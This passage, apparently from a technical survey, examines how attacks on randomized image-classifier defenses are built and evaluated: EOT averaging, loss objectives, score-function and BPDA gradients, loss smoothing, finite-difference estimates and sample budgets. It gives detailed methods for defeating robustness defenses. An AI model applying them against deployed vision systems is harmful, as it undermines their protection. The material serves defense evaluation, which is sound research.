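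That advantage is a little surprising, because the defense averages softmax outputs, and the cross-entropy of the mean softmax targets that averaged prediction directly. Sitawarin and colleagues point to vanishing gradients in the softmax and to the lower variance of the margin loss's gradients. The weights in the two-draw example suggest how these two causes are connected. If a few draws receive nearly all the weight, an average over ten draws is about as noisy as an average over those few.

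Feng and colleagues found that some inflated robustness claims about Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights from a probability distribution and average the resulting predictions, came partly from attacks that maximized the expected loss. Earlier work had reported 97.0% robust accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against 40 steps of PGD, but the corrected figure was 2.19%. The earlier code had averaged the gradients of separate losses, applied the softmax twice, and produced logits so large that many gradients were zero. The reevaluation fixed all three problems at once, so it doesn't show how much the choice of objective contributed.

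Feng and colleagues also say that averaging gradients gives a weaker attack when the loss is convex. Jensen's inequality alone doesn't establish this, because it compares the values of two objectives at the same image. The image that maximizes the larger objective can be worse for the attacker, as the two-draw example shows, but it isn't always.

### Whether the margin loss is unbiased

Sitawarin and colleagues also prefer the margin loss because, they argue, its gradient estimates are unbiased: applying a linear function to an average gives the same result as averaging the function's values. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, state more carefully that the margin is linear for a fixed rival class. The loss that Sitawarin and colleagues define takes the maximum over all rivals, which is not linear.

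Suppose a defense's randomness has two equally likely outcomes, and the correct class has a logit of 1 in both. One rival class has logits of 3 and −3, and another has −3 and 3. Each outcome gives a wrong label with a margin of 2. But each rival's mean logit is 0, so the margin of the mean logits is −1 and the prediction from them is correct. Estimating this margin from a single draw always gives 2. With two independent draws the estimate averages 0.5, and this average approaches −1 only as the number of draws grows.

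This bias disappears if the same rival leads in every sample. An attacker can guarantee this by choosing the rival in advance, at the risk of choosing a poor one. Sitawarin and colleagues tried a targeted version of the margin attack, which left robust accuracy at 59.7% after 800 steps, compared with 58.3% for the untargeted version. So removing this source of bias did not visibly strengthen the attack on their defense.

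### Bias from averaging only a few draws

The attacker can't compute the expected softmax exactly, so Salman and colleagues replaced it with the average over m sampled draws:

$$\nabla_x\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_y(t_i(x))\right).$$

This estimate converges to the right gradient as m grows, but it is biased for any fixed m. With one draw, the average inside the logarithm has a single term, so the sampled loss is the ordinary loss on that draw. Its expected value is the expected loss of classic EOT. As m grows, the expected value falls toward the loss of the expected softmax.

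For image A in the two-draw example, the sampled loss averages 1.96 with one draw, 1.32 with two, 0.83 with five and 0.79 with six, and approaches 0.67 as the number of draws grows. Image B always has a loss of 0.80. An attacker who samples five independent draws will therefore still rank A above B on average, and needs six to rank them correctly.

This bias matters less for the direction of each step. The sampled gradient equals $-\nabla_x \bar p/\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the sample's mean probability for the correct class. Dividing by $\bar p$ changes the gradient's length but none of its signs, and $\nabla_x \bar p$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected probability's gradient under the usual conditions for exchanging gradients and expectations. PGD with signed steps discards the length. The bias can still hurt the attack if it compares loss values to choose its best image or adjust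 its step size, or if it adds up unnormalized gradients from several steps. With more than two classes, cross-entropy on the mean logits is different because sampling noise also changes how much weight each wrong class gets.

Salman and colleagues noted that an attacker can drop the logarithm and minimize the expected probability of the correct class without changing the solution. They tried an unbiased estimate that needs only the network's outputs, but the attack was weak, and they suspected that the estimate's variance was too high. Their biased estimate produced their strongest attacks, which improved little beyond 128 draws.

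### Matching the objective to the score

A sensible starting point is the objective closest to the way the service produces its answer, or to the way the evaluator scores it.

| Service or score | What the attacker needs | Objective to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw, or average over draws | A high chance of error per draw | Loss of the expected softmax |
| Prediction from the mean softmax | A wrong averaged prediction | Loss of the expected softmax |
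| Prediction from the mean logits | A wrong averaged prediction | Loss of the expected logits |
| Majority vote | A wrong label that is more common than the correct one | Loss of the expected softmax |
| Worst of n | At least one error in n draws | Loss on draws that one perturbation can fool together |

These matches do not always give the strongest attack. Against the defense of Sitawarin and colleagues, attacking the mean logits worked better than attacking the mean softmax, which the defense used. It makes sense to try both and score the final images under the defense's own rule.

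*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines the attacker's goal for the single-draw score as maximizing the probability of a wrong label. The expected softmax only approximates this probability, and maximizing any of the three averages can miss a useful attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied defenses that pick one of several classifiers at random for each query. They proved that PGD on the expected loss can fail to find a working perturbation even when the classifiers are linear and the attacker computes the expectation exactly.

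For example, suppose two equally likely classifiers have margins of $0.9-\delta_1$ and $0.9-\delta_2$ in favor of the correct label, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are changes to two pixels, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. Using the whole budget on the first pixel fools only the first classifier, so half of all queries are misclassified. Splitting it equally moves each pixel by 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Yet the split gives a loss of 0.60 under all three objectives, while fooling one classifier gives between 0.51 and 0.54. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging at the softmax level as stronger than using the expected loss, but here both give the split a higher loss. The attack of Dbouk and Shanbhag instead works on one classifier at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy.

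The mistake is especially serious under the worst-of-n rule. An image that fools one of the two classifiers has a 99.9% chance of causing an error within ten tries, while the split never causes one. Sitawarin and colleagues say that the best attack under such a rule would be very different from EOT, because the attacker cares much less about the expectation. That is true when the expectation is of a loss or an output. But the chance of at least one error in n tries always rises with the error rate per draw, so maximizing the true error probability would still be optimal for an attacker who resubmits one image.

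With ten tries, an attacker needs an error rate of only 26% per draw for a 95% chance of success, so the attacker can concentrate on a minority of draws that one perturbation can fool. Maximizing an average over every draw may lower the success rate on that minority in exchange for small gains elsewhere. The minority can't be too rare, though. If it makes up only 1% of draws, even a perturbation that fools all of it will succeed within ten tries less than 10% of the time.

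## Computing gradients through a random defense

PGD needs the gradient of whichever average the attacker chooses. For many defenses, averaging the gradients from separate random draws gives the correct gradient. But if a defense uses rounding, pruning or other discontinuous operations, the result can be badly wrong, and more draws don't correct the error.

### When the exchange is valid

Write $\ell(x,t) = L(t(x),y)$ for the loss on image x when the defense draws t. The exchange of gradient and expectation that EOT relies on is valid under these conditions:

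- The distribution of t does not depend on x.
- For almost every t, the loss has a derivative at x.
- For each t, the loss near x changes by at most C(t) times the distance moved, and the average of C(t) is finite.

Random resizing and padding easily meets these conditions. It has a finite number of patterns with fixed probabilities, so the expectation is a sum that the attacker can differentiate term by term. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so networks built from them have kinks where no derivative exists. These rarely matter, because the loss is continuous at a kink and a random draw almost never lands exactly on one.

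Jumps in the loss can make EOT's gradient estimate wrong. Suppose a defense compares a pixel value x between 0 and 1 with a random threshold t, uniform on the same range, and the loss is 1 if x exceeds t and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is x, so its slope is 1. But on any single draw the loss is flat except at x = t, which has probability zero. An EOT attack therefore estimates the slope as 0, however many draws it averages.

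The third condition fails here. Raising x by a small amount h changes the loss with probability h, and the change divided by h is then 1/h. The mean of this ratio is 1 for every h, but on each fixed draw the ratio becomes zero once h is small enough. A bound C(t) would have to be at least $1/|t-x|$, which has an infinite mean.

Replacing the jump with a steep slope makes the exchange valid but not useful. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses a steep sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, to show how a small sample can hide the error in the estimated gradient. In the threshold example, let the loss be $1/(1+e^{-(x-t)/0.001})$ and x be 0.5. About 99% of the expected slope then comes from the 1% of thresholds within 0.005 of x. Ten draws all miss that range 90% of the time, and the attacker then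 gets ten gradients that are mostly near zero and agree so closely that the variance looks low.

### When the randomness depends on the input

If the probability of a draw depends on the image, changing a pixel changes both the loss on each draw and how often each draw occurs. For discrete draws with probabilities $p(t \mid x)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_x \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\ell(x,t) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\nabla_x \ell(x,t) + \sum_t \ell(x,t)\,\nabla_x p(t \mid x).$$

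Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the right-hand side equals

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x \ell(x,t)] + \mathbb{E}_t[\ell(x,t)\,\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x)].$$

Ordinary EOT computes only the first expectation. The second is the score-function term, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE.

Stochastic activation pruning needs this term because its sampling probabilities depend on the activations, which depend on the image. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) give activation $h_j$ in a layer the probability $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_i |h_i|$. The defense uses these probabilities to sample r activations with replacement, then sets the rest to zero. It divides each activation it keeps by the probability of picking it at least once, $1-(1-p_j)^r$, so that the expected value of each activation stays the same.

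Take a layer with two activations, $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, and let $r = 1$. Suppose the loss is the first pruned activation minus the second. The expected loss is $h_1 - h_2$, with gradient (1, −1). If the defense picks the first activation, the loss is $h_1/p_1 = h_1 + h_2$, with gradient (1, 1). If it picks the second, the loss is $-(h_1+h_2)$, with gradient (−1, −1). The two draws are equally likely, so EOT averages their gradients to (0, 0). The score-function term equals (1, −1) on either draw, so it accounts for the whole gradient of the expected loss.

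How much the attack loses depends on how its code handles the survival probabilities. If the code treats them as constants, the two gradients in this example become (2, 0) and (0, −2), and their average is correct because the loss is linear. In a deep network, the average would generally be biased.

Dhillon and colleagues wrote the attacker's gradient as an average over prunings and stated that the result holds for any random policy over the model's parameters. It holds only for policies that don't depend on the input, and theirs does, so the average omits a term. Athalye and colleagues also summed the gradients from individual draws, and still reduced accuracy to zero. An attack that omits the term can evidently break a weak defense, but its failure wouldn't show that a defense is strong.

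A distribution that depends on the input and a loss that jumps are two descriptions of the same problem. A program can pick the first activation by drawing a uniform number u and checking whether u is below $p_1$. The distribution of u doesn't depend on the image, but the loss for a fixed u jumps when $p_1$ crosses u, as it did at the random threshold.

### Pathwise and score-function estimates

An attacker can sometimes choose between the two kinds of gradient. Suppose a defense adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each pixel, so that the network receives $x + s\varepsilon$, where ε is standard Gaussian. Holding ε fixed and differentiating the loss L through the network gives the pathwise estimate, $\nabla L(x+s\varepsilon)$, which EOT uses. Treating the noisy image as a sample from a distribution centered on x gives the score-function estimate, $L(x+s\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon/s$,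 which needs only the value of the loss.

Both estimates are unbiased when the loss is continuous and doesn't grow too fast, but only the score-function estimate stays unbiased if the loss jumps. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) always prefer an unbiased estimate in principle, because it allows a guarantee that the optimization converges. They also stress low variance, which permits larger steps.

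The pathwise estimate usually has much lower variance than the score-function estimate. If the loss is linear with gradient a, every pathwise sample equals a exactly. A score-function sample has a total variance of $(d+1)\lVert a \rVert^2$ over d pixel values, even after the attacker subtracts the loss at x to reduce noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the attacker would have to average about 3,073 samples to bring the expected squared error down to the squared length of the gradient.

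The pathwise and score-function estimates can also be mixed, with more weight on the less noisy one. Onoda and colleagues warn that this weighting fails near a jump, where the pathwise estimate can look precise because the sample missed the rare large gradients. Their method tests for such cases and uses the score-function estimate instead. On standard robot-control tasks, however, controlling the variance worked well without a test for jumps. This finding may not apply to attacks, because robot simulators have jumps mostly at contacts, while a defense that rounds every pixel has them everywhere.

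The attack improves greatly when all the draws in a step use the same transformation order. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to a similar tradeoff, in which the attacker accepts some bias to reduce variance. The variance they measured fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but this includes only the variation among draws that share an order. If the attack picks a new order at every step, its gradient is unbiased over many steps and its total variance is higher, because one order affects all the draws at once. The measured drop therefore doesn't explain why the attack improved.

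### Replacing a missing gradient

BPDA, which swaps in a smoother function for the backward pass only, accepts bias in order to get a usable gradient. In the simplest version, for a defense g that returns an image close to its input, the substitute is the identity function:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attacker computes the network's gradient at the defended image and applies it to the original one. For a stochastic defense, the attacker does this for each random draw and averages the gradients. In the random threshold example, treating the defense as the identity gives a slope of 1 on every draw, which happens to be the exact slope of the defense's expected output.

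Athalye and colleagues used a closer substitute against thermometer encoding, a deterministic defense that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones showing which levels it exceeds. Their backward pass replaced each hard step with a ramp. On a network without adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both passes, instead of keeping the real defense in the forward pass, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against a defense that purifies images with a generative model.

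Using a substitute for a transformation can also be much worse than using none. Some of the image transformations in BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) have no useful derivative, so its designers attacked it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues could not get the original code or weights, so they rebuilt the defense for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten transformations applied to each image. They attacked 1,000 images using EOT for 40 steps with a perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels, and varied only the gradients between attacks.

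| Gradient used for the transformations | Robust accuracy, differentiable transformations only | Robust accuracy, full defense |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA networks (identity for a few) | 65.28% | 52.32% |
| Identity for all | 41.25% | 36.49% |
| Exact | 26.06% | not possible |
| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | not applicable | 25.24% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 87% and 88%. With 1,000 images, the choice of images adds about three points of uncertainty either way, far less than these gaps. The trained networks did worse than pretending that the transformations do nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect four causes:

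- The networks can't represent some transformations. Each output pixel depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel-wide image moves pixels much farther.
- Training may have stopped at a poor solution even where a good one existed.
- The networks learned from untransformed images, but in the attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already changed.
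- The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all ten transformations, so one bad approximation can spoil the result.

They didn't test these causes separately. Another problem is that the networks were trained to match the transformations' outputs, while an attack needs matching derivatives. Two functions can have similar values but very different slopes if one ripples around the other. The outputs weren't especially close either. Sitawarin and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, more than the attacker's whole budget.

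Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of such defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate them reliably. In their own defense, they replaced the rounding step in JPEG compression with $\mathrm{round}(x) + (x-\mathrm{round}(x))^3$ in both the forward and backward passes. This function has a nonzero derivative almost everywhere, but it jumps by 0.75 halfway between whole numbers. If a random offset is spread evenly over one rounding interval, the average derivative is 0.25, although the expected output rises with slope 1. Even gradients computed exactly from the formula can therefore be biased if the function has jumps.

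### Smoothing a jagged loss

Some defenses have no randomness, but their loss is so jagged that the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of how the loss changes nearby. The attacker can add random noise to the image and average the gradient over that noise. This applies the idea of EOT to randomness that the attacker supplies.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used it against k-winners-take-all, a defense in which a tiny change to the image can alter which activations the network keeps. As an image moved along a random direction, the loss stayed nearly flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed nearly flat again, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. An ordinary gradient measures the slope of one plateau, so it gives no information about the next jump.

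Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every pixel. The smoothed loss $\mathbb{E}_\eta[L(x+\eta)]$ has a gradient even where L jumps:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\eta[L(x+\eta)] = \frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\big(L(x+\eta)-L(x-\eta)\big)\,\eta\big].$$

This is a score-function estimate with paired noise. It includes the jumps because it compares losses on either side of them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, with s equal to the full budget of 8 brightness levels. The defense's designers had claimed 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

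The formula in the paper averages gradients at the noisy points, which would leave out the jumps. But the accompanying text proposes estimating gradients from differences in the loss, and *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, implements the attack that way. In the tutorial's demonstration on five images, PGD fooled the network on none, or on two when the software kept the best image from each run. The averaged attack, with 300 samples per step, fooled it on four.

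In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) also found jagged losses in several stochastic defenses. They point out that EOT improves the gradient estimate at the current image but provides no information about nearby images. Their attack therefore averages gradients over both noisy copies of the image and the defense's random draws. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a defense that adds learned noise to the network. Plain PGD left 50.6% accuracy, 16 draws at the current image left 49.1%, and 16 noisy copies with one draw each left 48.7%. Using 16 copies with 16 draws each left 34.8%.

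Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of averaging complement each other. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the combined attack computed 256 gradients per step and each of the others computed only 16. If the defense drew fresh noise for each copy, the attack with 16 copies also averaged over 16 draws, which may be why the two single methods scored almost the same. It would have been fairer to compare the combined attack with one that averaged over 256 draws at one point.

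The same paper provides better evidence from a deterministic defense, where EOT alone could not have helped. Smoothing lowered the defense's accuracy from 43.6% to 25.9% after 100 steps. This attack averaged gradients, so it could only have used the slopes between jumps, which were evidently informative enough.

### Estimating gradients from outputs alone

An attacker who can't differentiate the defense can still estimate a slope from two outputs. For one pixel and a distance h, the estimate is

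$$\frac{\ell(x+h,\,t_1)-\ell(x-h,\,t_2)}{2h}.$$

If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are independent and the loss at a fixed image has variance σ², the numerator of the finite-difference estimate has variance of about 2σ². Dividing by 2h gives the estimate a variance of about σ²/(2h²). As h shrinks, the true difference between the two losses shrinks too, but the noise in the numerator stays the same. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in the loss and h = 0.01, one estimate has a standard deviation of about 7, and the attacker needs to average 50 pairs of queries to reduce it to 1. With h = 0.001, that takes 5,000 pairs.

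A larger h reduces the noise but adds bias, because the loss curves. Li, Lam and Peng (2026), in *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, give the expected squared error with m pairs as approximately

$$B^2h^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2mh^2},$$

where B is one sixth of the expected loss's third derivative. The best h shrinks as $m^{-1/6}$, and the squared error then falls as $m^{-2/3}$. Halving the typical error takes eight times as many pairs, whereas averaging unbiased gradients would take four times as many.

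Using the same draw at both points removes most of the noise if the loss on each draw is smooth, because the random part largely cancels. Simulation researchers call this using common random numbers. Jin, Gao and Lam (2026), in *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization*, proved that the variance with independent draws grows at least as fast as one over the squared step, while with shared draws it stays bounded as the step shrinks. Their proof assumes smooth losses, but sharing helps with jumps too. For the hard random threshold at x = 0.5, where the true slope is 1, one estimate has these variances:

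| Distance h | Independent draws | Same draw at both points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.01 | about 1,250 | 49 |
| 0.001 | about 125,000 | 499 |

Both estimates average to the correct slope, which the pathwise gradient misses entirely. With shared draws, the variance still grows as h shrinks because the two points rarely fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but it grows as 1/h instead of 1/h².

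An attacker also needs many samples to try a nearby image and keep it only if the loss improves. *Sample complexity and scalability of adaptive-sampling trust-region methods for zeroth-order stochastic optimization* (2026) analyzes a search that makes this kind of comparison and needs more precise estimates as its steps get shorter. Halving the step multiplies the number of samples by 16 if the compared points use independent random draws, and by 4 if they share the same draws.

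A white-box attacker can use the same random draw in two runs by resetting the random number generator on a local copy of the defense, as long as both runs use the random numbers in the same way. Someone querying a remote service usually can't, because the service makes a fresh draw for each query. Randomness therefore adds considerably more work to query-based attacks on a remote service than to a white-box attack with good gradients.

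Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that this protection is temporary, since a determined attacker can average the noise away with more queries. Their deterministic defense alters the probabilities a service returns so that the gradients an attacker estimates from them point in a misleading direction, and repeated queries don't remove this bias. But the defense leaves the most likely label unchanged, so an attacker who has the model's weights, or who relies only on the predicted labels, can ignore it.

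## How many samples each attack step needs

Once an attacker has a usable gradient for a single draw, they have to choose m, the number of draws to average at each step. Hill and colleagues report that m is usually about 10 to 30. But the right number depends on how much the gradient varies between draws, and an attacker with limited computing time also has to weigh more draws per step against more steps.

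### How averaging reduces sign errors

Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be one pixel's gradient on m independent draws, each with mean μ and variance σ². The variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a sum by m divides its variance by m². The average therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m g_i\right) = \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

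PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of this average. If the average is roughly normal, its sign is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{m}\,|\mu|/\sigma)$, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table shows a pixel whose mean gradient is a tenth of the gradient's standard deviation. Each wrong step cancels a right one, so the average progress per step, as a fraction of the step size, is 1 minus twice the error rate.

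| Draws per step | Wrong sign | Average progress per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 35% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 400 | 2% | 95% |

Noise of roughly this strength occurs in practice. When Sitawarin and colleagues measured the signs of single-draw gradients for their random transformation defense, the variance per pixel was 0.97. A sign (1 or −1) with mean s has variance 1 − s², so a typical pixel's mean sign had an absolute value of about 0.17. A single draw would give the less common sign about 41% of the time. Under the normal approximation, averaging ten draws would reduce this to about 24%.

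The errors do less damage than one might expect from these rates, because a wrong sign on a pixel with a small mean gradient has little effect on the loss. Pixels whose gradients are large compared with their noise usually get the right sign even from one draw.

### Why many small steps also average

An attack with one draw per step still sees a new draw every time, and its mistaken moves partly cancel over many steps. This works better when the steps are small. Take the same pixel, allow it to change by up to 8 brightness levels, and suppose its mean gradient stays constant. The pixel then follows a random walk that drifts in the right direction, and PGD stops it at the limits. In the long run, it spends this much time on the wrong side of its original value:

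| Draws per step | Step size | Time on the wrong side | Gradients needed to reach the limit at average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 levels | 28% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5 levels | 6% | 200 |
| 10 | 2 levels | 7% | 160 |

Cutting the step size to a quarter helps about as much here as averaging ten draws, and it uses a similar number of gradients.

But signed steps average the signs of the gradients, which can give a different direction from the average gradient. In the earlier example of a defense that swaps two pixels half the time, the average gradient raises both pixels, but the signs on single draws are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which cancel. An attack that starts from the original image and uses one draw per step would always move the two pixels in opposite directions and make no progress on average. With two draws per step, half the steps would average one gradient of each kind and raise both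 pixels.

Even with normal noise, taking signs loses some information. If the pixel in the first table takes 100 steps with one draw each, and no limit stops it, it ends up on the wrong side about 21% of the time, counting ties as half. The average of 100 draws has the wrong sign 16% of the time.

### What convergence theory says about the trade-off

Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for stochastic gradient methods. If the function is smooth and convex and the variance of the gradient estimate is at most σ², now summed over all pixels, then a suitable step size gives an error of

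$$O\left(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

after T steps. This applies to minimizing a convex function, so an attacker who maximizes the loss would need the loss to be concave in the image. A neural network's loss generally isn't, and the result also assumes ordinary gradient steps, not signed ones. It is therefore only a rough guide to how an attack will behave.

Averaging m draws replaces σ with $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If the attacker can afford N = km gradients in total, the two terms become

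$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{mk}} = \frac{m}{N} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The noise term depends only on the total budget, because extra draws per step reduce the noise in each step but leave fewer steps, and the two effects cancel. The other term grows with m. Bubeck (2014) derives the same trade-off in *Convex Optimization* for training on small batches of data. Apart from constants, extra draws do little harm until m exceeds about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, so an attacker facing noisier gradients can average more draws per step. According to Bubeck, averaging more draws is useful because several processors can compute them in parallel and because gradients at the same point can sometimes share calculations.

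Without convexity, theory guarantees only that the method will reach a point where the gradient is small. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives the well-known figure of $O(\tau^{-4})$ steps to reach a gradient of length τ, so halving τ can take 16 times as many steps. The number grows this quickly because the noise persists where the mean gradient vanishes. If the noise shrinks along with the mean gradient, the method needs about as many steps as one that uses exact gradients. An attack comes close to this easier case when nearly the same perturbation works best on every draw of the defense's randomness, so one draw per step should be enough to defeat such a defense.

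### Five published attacks without the averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether published attacks had needed EOT. They took the code of five successful attacks that averaged gradients over 10 to 1,000 draws per step, cut the draws to one, and retuned the number of steps and the step size where necessary.

| Defense | Published steps × draws | Success | Retuned steps × draws | Success | Step size before and after |
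|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% | 0.1, 0.001 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% | 0.1, 0.1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% | 0.01, 0.0004 |
| Detector based on Gaussian noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% | 0.0008, 0.0004 |

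The first three attacks still worked with 10 to 150 times fewer gradients. The retuned attack on the cropping defense used only one random patch of the image per step, even though the defense takes a vote over 30.

The reduction in gradient computations for k-winners-take-all is larger than the table shows. For this defense, each draw is a sample of the noise that the attacker adds to smooth the loss. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the published code used 100 draws per step at first, 1,000 from the 20th step and 20,000 from the 40th. The total is about 1.2 million gradients, rather than the 100,000 listed in the table.

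Gao and colleagues attribute their results to an "implicit expectation across iterations", meaning that successive steps average over the randomness. This can't fully explain the results for resizing and padding, where the attack's step size of 0.1 is more than three times the perturbation budget of 0.031. If the attack used signed steps, each step pushed every pixel to one limit or the other, whatever its previous position, so the perturbation couldn't average over steps. The attack probably worked because gradients from different resizing and padding patterns mostly agreed. The attack on pruning did average over steps, since it used Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients.

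The table also doesn't show which attack is stronger when both succeed every time. A smaller perturbation budget might have revealed an advantage for EOT. Only the detector row compares attacks with equal gradient budgets. EOT beat the single-draw attack there by 3.9 points, though Gao and colleagues say they didn't tune the single-draw attack's step size further.

### When averaging pays

Gao and colleagues also compared attacks with equal gradient budgets on a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image on 1,000 ImageNet images, 50 steps with one draw per step and 10 steps with five draws per step both succeeded on 100% of images in untargeted attacks and 99.0% in targeted ones. Against a defense that adds several kinds of random noise, targeted attacks using 100 steps with one draw per step and 10 steps with ten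 draws per step also both succeeded on close to 100% of images.

EOT did better against randomized smoothing with strong Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full pixel range, a targeted attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time. Plain PGD, with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, succeeded 34.8% of the time. EOT also beat plain PGD at every other gradient budget tested at this noise level. At a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough.

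The choice of about 1,000 images probably doesn't explain the 5.5-point gap, since even two separate samples of that size would usually differ by less than 4.3 points, but the step size may explain part of it. Gao and colleagues reported the best of four step sizes for each attack, from 0.5 to 4 brightness levels. For two of the retuned attacks in the table, they had used a step of only 0.1 levels. According to their appendix, plain PGD does better with small steps and EOT with larger ones, which fits the random walk above. Against k-winners-take-all, single draws with small steps and averaged draws with large steps made almost the same progress per gradient. A step below 0.5 levels might therefore have helped the single-draw attack on randomized smoothing.

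Gao and colleagues conclude that EOT helps only when a defense is random enough, and they found that most published stochastic defenses were not. They also proved in a simple setting that such defenses weaken as the model learns to ignore their randomness. They don't suggest dropping EOT from strong evaluations, and they did not test the full version of BaRT or any diffusion purification defense. They also give no way to tell in advance whether a defense is random enough. The size of the mean gradient compared with the variation between draws is a better guide than the amount of randomness, which is unreliable because a defense can have thousands of random settings that all produce similar gradients.

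### When a prediction survives an attack computed on other draws

The attacker averages gradients over m draws, but the defense makes its prediction with a different set of n draws. Däubener and Fischer worked out when that prediction stays correct despite the attack. Suppose the defense averages its class scores over the n draws. For a wrong class c, let $M_c$ be the correct class's lead over c on the original image, and $G_c$ the gradient of that lead. Both depend on the n prediction draws. Let δ be the perturbation the attacker computed from the m draws, and $\alpha_c$ the angle between δ and $-G_c$, the direction that reduces the lead fastest.

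If the scores are linear in the image, and both sets of draws classify the original image correctly, the prediction survives exactly when

$$\lVert G_c \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\alpha_c < M_c \quad \text{for every wrong class } c.$$

The left-hand side is how much the perturbation reduces the lead. Suppose the lead is 2, its gradient has length 4 and the perturbation has length 1. A perfectly aimed perturbation reduces the lead by 4, which changes the label. If the cosine is only 0.25, the reduction is 1 and the label stays the same. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the perturbation doesn't reduce the lead.

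For curved but smooth scores, adding $\frac{L}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the left-hand side gives a sufficient condition, where L bounds how quickly the gradients change. Däubener and Fischer tested both conditions on 100 clothing images with a Bayesian network, using ten draws for the attack and ten for the prediction. The linear condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations. The smooth condition was too strict to be useful, and the share of images meeting it fell toward zero as perturbations grew.

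The number of attack draws affects the angle. Suppose the attacker takes one step along the average gradient of the lead, and the noise is spread evenly over many pixels. Let $\bar G$ be the mean gradient, and let s² be the total variance of a single-draw gradient divided by $\lVert \bar G\rVert^2$. Then, approximately,

$$\cos\alpha_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+s^2/m)(1+s^2/n)}}, \qquad \lVert G_c\rVert \approx \lVert \bar G\rVert\sqrt{1+s^2/n}.$$

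Multiplying these gives $\lVert \bar G\rVert/\sqrt{1+s^2/m}$, and n cancels. With few prediction draws, the attack direction aligns less closely with the gradient, but the gradient is longer by the same factor. Däubener and Fischer showed that this cancellation holds for the expected reduction in the lead. If every pixel's mean gradient is a tenth of its standard deviation, s² is 100. One attack draw then achieves about 10% of the reduction that the exact mean gradient would, 20 draws achieve 41%, 100 achieve 71%, and 400 achieve 89%.

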